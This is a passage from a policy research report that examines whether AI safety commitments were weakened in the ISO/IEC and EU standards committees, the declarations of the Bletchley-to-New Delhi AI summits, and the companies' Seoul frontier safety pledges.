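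The best evidence of deliberate weakening would be in the records of how comments were resolved. National bodies submit comments on a standard form that identifies the clause, gives the objection and proposes new wording, and the working group records its response in the last column. A full set of these forms would show which country asked to change "shall" to "should" and whether it succeeded, but not always who was behind the request. A comment from Ireland or Germany may have come from one company on the national committee.

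The vote gives national bodies more leverage over the wording. A country that votes against an enquiry draft must give technical reasons and can name the changes that would win its support. It may be bluffing, as in the bargaining model described earlier. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from poorer countries often abstained because they participated less in the work, which leaves more of the bargaining to countries with large delegations.

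The public cannot see the comment forms, early drafts or lists of experts. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) recommends that ISO and IEC publish more data on votes, proposals and contributions. An outsider who obtained a standard's enquiry draft could compare it with the published text, but this would reveal only late changes, because the experts have usually been negotiating for a year or more by the enquiry stage.

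### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so it prescribes how an organisation runs its processes, not what its product must achieve. To meet it, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, and consider their effects on individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation may leave some out if it justifies this in writing.

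ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, contains only recommendations, and a company cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, to AI, and can help a company notice risks particular to AI, such as poor training data.

A company can meet a management standard without making a safe product. Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable.

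Suppose two companies sell software that suggests drug doses to hospitals. Company A decides to accept dangerous suggestions in up to 5% of cases, and Company B sets its limit at 0.1%. A measures a rate of 4% in its tests. It records the result, its managers approve the remaining risk, and it can still be certified. B measures 0.3%, which exceeds its own limit, so it has to reduce the risk or have its managers formally accept it. B has more work to do under the standard, although its software makes dangerous suggestions less than a tenth as often.

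The standard still has some value in this case. A has had to measure its error rate and name the managers who accepted it, and a court or regulator might later ask for that record. An auditor could also object if A had ignored a legal limit or the harm to patients. But the certificate shows a hospital that A manages its risks in an orderly way, not that the software is safe. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction in explaining why a 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

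### The case for standards without numbers

Supporters of process standards reply that nobody could have written a good numerical limit for many AI risks. Roberts and Ziosi make this argument about bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Older systems sort people into groups, such as job applicants to interview or reject, so a tester can compare the results for men and women. A language model produces text for thousands of different purposes, and what counts as a fair result is much less clear. Developers also update their models frequently, so a certificate may soon lose its value.

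Countries disagree about the right limit too. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If an employer hires half of its male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would be a warning sign. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system built to this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should write general standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed tests to faster organisations, such as the industry consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes.

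Experience in Europe gives this defence some support. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the European technical standard on accuracy has metrics and methods, but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. The European committee did not set one even though it had a legal mandate to support binding safety rules. This support is only moderate because companies are well represented on that committee too.

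The argument works better for language models than for narrower systems. Roberts and Ziosi describe bias in systems that classify people as well researched, with several established techniques for reducing it. For these systems, the main obstacle to setting a limit is disagreement about values, not a lack of measurements. Immature measurement also doesn't explain why ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies keep their test results private, since a standard could require companies to publish them without setting a limit. It is not public whether anyone proposed such a requirement in SC 42.

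### What the EU asked of its own committee

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law). By November 2025 their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had published or was developing 40 standards and had marked 31 of them as future harmonised standards.

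| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Standards the EU requested |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | An organisation and its processes | High-risk AI systems and the companies that supply them |
| Risks that matter | Risks to the organisation's objectives, including effects on people | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Legal effect in the EU | None on its own | Presumption of compliance, once the EU cites the standard |

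Because of that legal effect, moving a safety test into an informative annex matters more in a harmonised standard than in an SC 42 standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the drafters label each clause normative or informative to make clear what the presumption covers.

EU officials have found the international standards insufficient. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in 2023 the Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded that important elements of the international work did not fully match the AI Act. The Commission later told the group in writing that ISO/IEC 42001 does not align with the Act, because ISO understands risk as risk to an organisation. That explanation slightly oversimplifies the standard, which also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. But a company can still weigh those effects against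 its commercial objectives, which is a poor fit for a law meant to protect people's rights.

These gaps do not show that SC 42 weakened anything. ISO's definition of risk comes from its general work on risk management and is older than SC 42. An anonymous expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the problem came up in JTC 21. SC 42 seems to have inherited a definition that suited companies rather than replaced a stricter one. ISO/IEC 42001 was also largely complete before EU lawmakers agreed on the final AI Act, so the Act's requirements are a poor baseline for judging it.

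The same expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as Europe's standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and was also the editor for the quality management standard in JTC 21. If the push had succeeded, companies could have used a general management standard to show that they met part of the AI Act, which is a product safety law. JTC 21 instead agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. If the expert described it correctly, the push failed, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

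SC 42's wording can still reach European law by this route. Hennessy and Mügge count about 20 SC 42 projects that overlap with JTC 21's plans for harmonised standards. The Commission decides whether to cite the finished standards, and for AI it has said it will assess them itself instead of relying on its usual outside consultants. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had intervened in both committees when drafts departed from the AI Act. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that some of the pressure on SC 42 has been towards stronger wording.

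### Late standards and the postponement of the AI Act

The Commission had wanted the European standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures and gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group to finish before the regular working groups saw them again. National bodies in the United States and Europe expressed concern about this departure from the usual consensus process. Gardhouse and colleagues reported in 2026 that the standards were expected in the last quarter of that year.

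In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and linking their start to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states replaced that link with fixed dates, as *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

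The late standards were one official reason for the postponement. The regulation also cites missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), mentions both the standards and the authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues call the late standards "a key factor". The postponement clearly weakened the commitment as measured by deadlines.

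Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 because they preferred to work through ISO and IEC. The delay also has ordinary explanations. The Commission allowed about two years for ten subjects, when a single ISO standard can take three. Harmonised standards had never had to protect fundamental rights before. Roberts and Ziosi heard that including more kinds of participants had slowed standards work, because newcomers reopened points that others had nearly settled. Companies that sell high-risk systems also have a reason to want the standards on time, because it is harder to know how to comply without them.

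Linking the duties to the standards would have given any participating company that wanted more time a reason to prolong the drafting, at least until the final cut-off dates in the Commission's proposal. With fixed dates, the duties begin even if the standards are not ready, so further delay helps such a company only if lawmakers postpone the Act again.

### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part or whom others described as members. It found 143. Of these, 55% came from companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

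The sample covers the European committee rather than SC 42, and it comes from a campaign group. The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, and some members do not mention the committee online. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their role, because it can bring them clients. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. Hennessy and Mügge cite a later figure of more than 1,000 participants, which would make the sample less than a seventh of the committee.

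Better data come from three national committees that publish their membership lists. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a Corporate Europe Observatory press release on the same research, reports that corporate members make up 56% of the committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

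Several interviewees described employees of one company representing several countries. An anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then learning that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague at the same company who represented another country. When colleagues represent different countries, their company's view can look like broad agreement. However, neither account identifies the company or the clause, and colleagues could coordinate to strengthen a text as well as to weaken it.

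Roberts and Ziosi provide the best independent check on these accounts. They interviewed 50 experts chosen to represent a wide range of views, including people who write standards, use them or work for rival organisations. Some interviewees said that established technology companies place experts on several national committees to influence the international result. Newer AI companies such as OpenAI were largely absent. They had no tradition of standards work and preferred faster forums, where they also had more direct influence. If this account is right, the developers with the most to lose from strict rules on advanced models took little part in writing the standards.

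The study supports the claim that some companies have unusual access to the process. It does not show what they did with that access, because it focuses on bias in language models and does not trace particular clauses through drafting. Few people do this work, so the 50 interviewees may know some of the people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. The two studies are therefore not entirely independent evidence.

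Civil society has more access to SC 42 than to some other international committees. Hennessy and Mügge quote an EU advisory forum's complaint that certain ISO and IEC committees had refused to admit the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards as liaison organisations. ISO lists both as liaisons to SC 42, which gives them access to its documents but no vote. But using that access takes time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

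#### China and the United States

China is now the most active country across ISO and IEC as a whole, according to the United States Studies Centre. Over two decades, the number of leadership positions it holds in technical committees grew five- to 17-fold, depending on the measure, while American involvement levelled off or declined. The centre found no sign yet that China had captured either organisation. China's rise mostly reflected its growing economy and research. European countries held more positions than their innovation output would suggest.

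*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes China's extensive work on AI standards in ISO and IEC as part of its effort to lead internationally. China has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send and how many proposals they submit. These incentives reward activity, so they could explain a large Chinese presence even if China has no wish to weaken safety rules.

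The United States holds SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's business plan lists its chair as American. Corporate Europe Observatory identifies the chair as a vice president of Futurewei, the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. He would therefore count as American by country but Chinese by employer. Hennessy and Mügge note that the Trump administration rejects "onerous" AI regulation but still wants the United States to lead in standard-setting. This shows an interest in particular outcomes, but they leave the tactics of both governments to future research.

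### What can be inferred without the drafts

*Bias baked in* comes closest to alleging strategic dilution in SC 42, but only in one sentence. An anonymous expert who worked in both committees said that technology companies' lobbying often kept ISO/IEC standards at the level of recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. If true, this would identify who weakened the standards and why. But the expert named no standard, draft or company, and the standards would probably also have remained recommendations if most members thought the technology was not ready for requirements. This account is a reason to look for documents, but it is not enough to conclude that the standards were deliberately weakened.

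Corporate presence is very weak evidence of deliberate weakening. *Bias baked in* cites a 2004 study in which industry and consultants together made up about half of the participants in ISO's work. The 55% in JTC 21 is close to that, so a similar share probably exists in many committees that nobody accuses of weakening safety rules. Investigators would expect to see such a share whether or not a company had softened a clause, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Evidence that one employer coordinated several delegations is more informative, because it shows an effort to influence the result and to make support look wider than it was, but it still has to be matched to a change in the text.

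ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own limits, and ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so presenting either as proof that an AI system is safe overstates what it requires. SC 42's closed files probably contain much of the evidence on whether an earlier draft required more. If one company had worked through several national bodies to change the same "shall" to "should", the comment forms might show near-identical requests from different countries, with the working group's reply beside each one.

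## Government declarations at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Outsiders can see more of how governments wrote the summit declarations than of how SC 42 writes its standards. The final texts are short and free to read, and late drafts from Paris and New Delhi are public. Comparing a draft with its final version shows what negotiators changed in the last days. Comparing one summit's declaration with the next is less reliable, because the hosts and participants changed. If a promise is missing from a later declaration, negotiators may have removed it, or the new host may never have proposed it.

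### The four summits compared

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the short *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the longer and more specific *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministerial statement is the better one to compare with Bletchley because 25 countries joined both, although China joined only the Bletchley Declaration.

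The AI Action Summit in Paris issued the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* in February 2025. The Canadian prime minister's office lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Risks named | misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | help with chemical or biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, self-replication | harm to information integrity | none, only "potential security aspects" |
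| Actions promised | support a research network, build risk-based policies | share test data, write testing guidelines, propose risk thresholds | keep addressing information risks, start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | foster "shared understanding" |
| Deadlines | none | threshold proposals before the Paris summit | none | none |
| Follow-up | another meeting in 2024 | a final scientific report before the Paris summit | several other conferences and the UN dialogue | "continued cooperation" |

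The Bletchley Declaration is a more modest baseline for the later summits than its reputation suggests. Governments promise, or "resolve", to support research and keep cooperating, but they only "encourage" developers to be open about how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times.

The Seoul ministerial statement uses weaker verbs than the Bletchley declaration. Its ministers mostly "plan" or "aim" to do things, whereas Bletchley's signatories "resolve" to do them. But the Seoul statement is stronger in that it describes the dangers more precisely and sets the only deadline for a safety task in any of the four texts.

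The Paris statement asks for much less on safety, but it covers subjects that Bletchley barely touched, such as AI's energy use, its effects on jobs and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Someone who worries more about jobs than about biological weapons could reasonably call it an improvement. In Paris, governments also reaffirmed their earlier agreement at the UN to hold a dialogue on AI governance. The first UN dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

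In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They promised no safety work of their own and did not mention the next summit.

### Counting "safety" and "risk"

Word counts are a popular way to show this decline. The most detailed published table is in Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, which lists 82 uses of "safety" or "safe" and 57 of "risk" for Bletchley. The Bletchley declaration itself contains 15 and 18. The figures for Paris, 6 and 1, match the Paris statement. The table therefore seems to compare several Bletchley documents with only one from Paris, which exaggerates the decline. It also lists no words beginning with "open" for New Delhi, although that declaration mentions "open-source AI applications".

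A fairer count uses only the declarations and allows for their length.

| Text | Approximate length | "Safety" | Per 1,000 words | "Risk" or "risks" | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 words | 12 | 10.6 | 18 | 15.9 |
| Seoul leaders | 680 words | 8 | 11.8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Seoul ministers | 1,770 words | 20 | 11.3 | 22 | 12.4 |
| Paris | 795 words | 4 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| New Delhi | 900 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

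The count for the Seoul leaders' text leaves out an annex on safety science, which would nearly triple its uses of "safety". From the Seoul ministers' text to the Paris statement, the rate for "safety" fell by a little more than half, while the rate for "risk" fell by about 90%. The second figure describes the change better, because the passages in the Paris statement that still use "safety" require very little. The four remaining uses are in the name of the Bletchley summit, in praise of earlier cooperation, in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and in a list of questions for "global reflection".

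The zeros for New Delhi are correct, but the host did raise the subject in speeches. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "human safety" and "mitigating risks", as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports. Those words do not appear in the declaration.

### The promise to define severe risk

The only deadline the Seoul ministers set concerned thresholds, the levels of danger above which a model needs extra safeguards or should not be released. A hypothetical example is the point at which a model raises an untrained person's chance of making a known pathogen from 1% to 10%. Without agreed thresholds, each developer decides for itself when a test result is alarming.

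The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify such thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, wording so qualified that a discussion paper nobody adopted would have satisfied it. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the promise sound firmer by announcing that 27 nations "commit to work together". That moves it from about step 3 to step 5 on the ladder of verbs.

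The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no account of progress and no new date. Of the 27 countries that had made the promise, 21 signed in Paris, including the summit's co-chairs, France and India. Those 21 could have reported on their own work without committing the other 37 signatories.

They also had a forum for that work. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations that met for seven months before the summit. The two chaired it for India and France. Its task was to map the whole field of AI governance, including safety frameworks, so thresholds would have fallen within its remit.

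Governments let the deadline for the thresholds promise pass and did not mention it in their next declaration. No later text amended the promise, so strictly speaking they did not dilute it. They may simply have neglected it, since the Seoul ministers had not made any country or institution responsible for the proposals. Outside the declarations, companies promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, and the International AI Safety Report that scientists presented in New Delhi discusses dangerous-capability thresholds, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Governments have still not set thresholds in a summit declaration.

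### The Paris draft

The surviving drafts show that negotiators did not remove the thresholds from the Paris statement in the last 12 days before it was finalised. *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reproduces a full draft dated 30 January 2025 that already lacked thresholds. Apart from dates, capital letters and the number of countries, its wording is almost identical to the final statement's, and the paragraph on safety is unchanged.

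A third version comes from the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council's secretariat sent to EU governments on 7 February. It differs in two places:

- A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The leaked draft has no such note, but the final statement does. This might look like a late cut in coverage, but the note describes the limit as the approach of earlier summits, and it may simply have dropped out of the leaked copy.
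- One sentence reports that governments "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the leaked draft and in the final text, they "take notes" of discussions in other forums instead. Either negotiators changed the sentence and then changed it back, or the secretariat circulated a version older than the date on its cover.

Neither change affects what anyone has to do about dangerous models.

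#### What it means to "note" a commitment

All three versions include the words "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" (at Bletchley and Seoul). In UN resolutions, "note" and "take note of" express neither approval nor disapproval, while words such as "welcome" and "commend" express approval. A government that notes a pledge takes on no duty to keep, promote or check it.

Drafters choose carefully between "welcome" and "note". In the Seoul declaration, leaders "welcome" their own governments' statement on safety science but only "note" the companies' safety pledges. The difference was reasonable because governments were not parties to the pledges and could not promise that companies would keep them.

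The Paris wording is therefore less of a retreat than it appears. If "voluntary commitments" refers to the companies' pledges, governments used the same verb, "note", in Paris as at Seoul. This neutral verb also made the Paris statement easier to sign for the 37 countries that had not joined the Seoul ministers. But the statement contained no stronger language alongside it. Governments commended the role of the earlier summits and noted the commitments made there, but did not undertake to continue the safety work.

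### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

According to a brief summary by CEPA, a Washington think tank, the two governments argued that the statement would slow innovation and did not do enough on security. The first complaint matches a summit speech by the American vice president, JD Vance, who attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against working with China. That suggests security was more of a British concern.

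A government worried about innovation would want a less demanding text, while one worried about security would want a more demanding one, at least on security. In the bargaining model described earlier, nobody refuses a text for being too weak, because a weak agreement is still better than none. A real government, however, may refuse a weak text if signing it would suggest that the problem was being dealt with. It may also give a respectable reason for refusing when it is really following an ally. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought that Britain should consider refusing if the United States did.

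The statement places no duty on companies, so it is hard to see how it could have slowed innovation. Transformer expected the new American administration to object to the statement's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. If that was the main reason for the American refusal, safety commitments had little to do with it.

### What France wanted

The French organisers had their own reasons to give catastrophic risk little space. According to Transformer, the summit's lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* uses the same phrase, promising "a shift from science fiction to reality", with 50 public-interest projects on show. In a background note, the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, looks forward to European companies becoming "tomorrow's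 international artificial intelligence champions". France announced €109 billion of AI investment around the summit.

This partly reflected the mood in Europe. One person who attended all four summits said on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that Paris marked a turn towards economic opportunity because Europeans no longer wanted others to see them only as regulators.

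Bouverot's remark is evidence of sincere disagreement, although the Paris statement gives only mixed support to gathering more evidence. The Seoul ministers had linked thresholds to collecting more data on severe risks, and the Paris statement includes neither. But it does support a UN scientific panel on AI, which could supply evidence.

### The New Delhi draft and the "AI Safety Commons"

The adopted New Delhi text differs only in copy-editing from the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026, so any argument over substance came before then. On 13 February the Council's secretariat recirculated the same text for the European Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf.

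In the declaration, governments recognise the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. The advisory firm DGA Group reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that negotiators changed the name from the originally proposed "AI Safety Commons". The firm writes that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but it does not name a government or cite a document.

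The renaming is plausible, but only one secondary source reports it, and no official paper seems to confirm it. The draft of 10 February already has "Trusted AI Commons". An earlier draft with the other name would confirm the change, and a delegation's written comments could show who asked for it.

Even if American negotiators did ask for the Commons' new name, the change was a small dilution at most. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, the Commons still consists of safety resources: evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and ways to reduce bias. India hosts a small secretariat for it. By February 2026, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, had endorsed it. The United States had not, despite the new name.

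#### Missing words

The official papers show a wider pattern in the vocabulary. India organised the summit around seven working groups, and three of the declaration's headings differ from the groups' names in more than spelling or length.

| Working group | Heading in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Access for Social Empowerment |
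| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Economic Growth and Social Good |

India was still using the name "Safe and Trusted AI" in December 2025, when the group met in Chennai and held CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), an official summit event. By 10 February, "Safe" had become "Secure" in the heading. The declaration also avoids "diversity", "inclusive" and "sustainable", language of the kind Transformer had expected to keep the United States from signing in Paris.

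The declaration omits words that India itself liked to use, many of which the American administration was known to dislike. This pattern is perhaps five times as likely if the drafters were trying to win the American signature as if they were simply writing down India's own priorities. It is much weaker evidence that American officials asked for the omissions, because the Indian hosts had watched the Paris summit and could have guessed what the Americans would object to.

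The New Delhi declaration also never mentions human rights, which the Paris statement mentions several times. Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration but had not signed the Paris statement. They are at least as likely as the United States to have welcomed the omission.

#### The American signature

On Friday 20 February, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Aletihad (2026) reports that India had meant to release the declaration that day but waited until Saturday to collect more signatures. Vaishnaw said that there was "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers. Common Dreams, an American news site, assumed that the United States would not sign.

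The text of the New Delhi declaration changed only by copy-editing after the previous week, so the extra day produced no concessions. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The American signature fits that view, because the declaration creates neither. That Friday, the United States also signed a separate declaration with India that called for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

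### Why the declarations became thinner

#### Pressure from one government

The timing suggests that American pressure is unlikely to explain why the Paris declaration says so little about severe risks. The leaked draft already barely mentioned them ten days after President Trump took office. The previous administration had signed the stronger texts at Bletchley and Seoul, so it had little reason to want them abandoned. The new administration could have objected within those ten days, but French drafters trying to please it would probably not have kept "inclusive and sustainable" in the title.

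The American refusal shows that a weak safety text does not guarantee wide participation. France accepted a less substantial text on safety, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, still did not sign. It might have refused a stronger text too, but since it did not sign this one, a stronger text could not have reduced American participation. This also means that critics cannot blame the American refusal for the missing thresholds.

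The case for American influence is stronger for the New Delhi declaration, because its wording is consistent with the American decision to sign. But no public document shows that the United States asked for that wording. The declaration imposes no duties, so including the word "safety" would not have obliged the United States to do anything, and any American objection may have been to the word itself.

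#### The hosts' agendas

This explanation fits Paris best, because the host's priorities were already visible in the leaked draft. France chaired the summit, led the drafting, had stated its priorities publicly, and got a statement that matched them. Its hope of building European champions also gave it a commercial interest in an undemanding text. But that interest alone proves little, and Bouverot's scepticism explains the text equally well.

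India wanted the New Delhi summit to be about development, which explains why the Indian foreign ministry's text emphasizes access and growth. That agenda does not explain why the word "safe" disappeared, since India had used it in the name of a working group.

#### More countries

The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 90 as the declarations became less substantive, as a trade-off between depth and breadth would predict. However, four summits are too few to prove it, and the details fit poorly. The Seoul leaders were the smallest group, yet they used the word "risk" less than half as often as the 27 ministers did. The 28 countries at Bletchley included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and all 28 accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm. It is hard to name a country that joined later that would have refused that sentence and whose refusal would have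 mattered more than one from those countries.

Getting many countries to sign probably mattered more in New Delhi, where the host openly treated the number of endorsers as a goal. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when India released the declaration, and four more have joined since. Writing a text that almost any government can sign is an ordinary diplomatic choice, and it weakens the result even if nobody pushes for an exemption.

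The four declarations show clear dilution on safety between Seoul and Paris, and again between Paris and New Delhi. The Paris text mostly reflects the host's choices. The New Delhi text probably reflects an effort to include as many countries as possible, above all the United States. On the public record, neither case meets the conditions for strategic dilution.

### Preparations for Geneva

The trend may not continue. On 9 November 2026, France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Canada released it the same day as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). In the version the Government of the Netherlands published a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and accept a collective responsibility to protect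 citizens, businesses and institutions. France, which hosted the 2025 summit, thus returned to the language of risk within two years. This supports the view that the hosts' priorities shape these texts and can change quickly.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the government's plans. The two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and ensuring its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

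La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss government expects to spend about six million francs on the summit and has ruled that sponsors may have no influence. The government also gives preparatory events a "Road to Geneva" label. One in Lausanne in September covered sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, wants the summit to give developing countries a larger role and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses.

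No draft declaration seems to be public yet. The Paris and New Delhi drafts reached EU governments only days before each summit, when little remained to negotiate. To find out who changes what in Geneva, researchers would need the first version that Switzerland circulates and governments' comments on it.

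## Company pledges made at the summits and what became of them

At the Seoul summit, companies made a firmer promise about dangerous models than governments did. Ministers only planned to work on risk thresholds, but on 21 May 2024 sixteen AI developers pledged to set their own in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, and four more companies joined later.

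Most of the signatories then wrote their own safety frameworks, and several have revised them. These revisions are easier to investigate than changes to the governments' texts, because the earlier versions are public and it is clear who changed them. The main uncertainty is why the companies made the changes.

### What the companies promised

The signatories "undertake" to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, they will set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. They "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They will also report publicly on how they carry out the commitments. These verbs are at step 5 on the ladder, above the "should" of the G7 code, and the companies made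 these promises themselves.

However, several phrases leave the judgement to the firm:

- Companies assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text.
- They continue with a risky model only "if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so developers judge their own models.
- They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do too little good to justify the harm.
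- They explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

Each company also chooses its own thresholds. The commitments state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but do not specify who should be able to do so.

The text also allows revisions. Companies' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. One of those paragraphs contains the promise not to deploy, so a company can arguably drop even that promise without breaking the pledge, if it explains why. A company breaks the pledge if it softens its framework without giving reasons.

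### Four ways to weaken a pledge after signing it

A company can miss the deadline for a pledge, or it can weaken the pledge. It can redefine a threshold so that a model that would have crossed the old one does not cross the new one, add an exception that depends on what its rivals do, or replace a promise with an aim, for example by changing "will" to "may".

Exceptions for rivals need the most care, because one company's use of an exception can loosen another's limit. Suppose two developers each promise not to release a model more than one point riskier than the riskiest rival model on the market, which is at 3. The first releases a model at 4, the second releases one at 5, and the first then releases one at 6. The risk score has doubled, although both companies kept their promises. The case for such exceptions is that a careful company with a fixed limit may lose customers to less careful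 ones without making anyone safer.

### Who published a framework, and how strong the frameworks are

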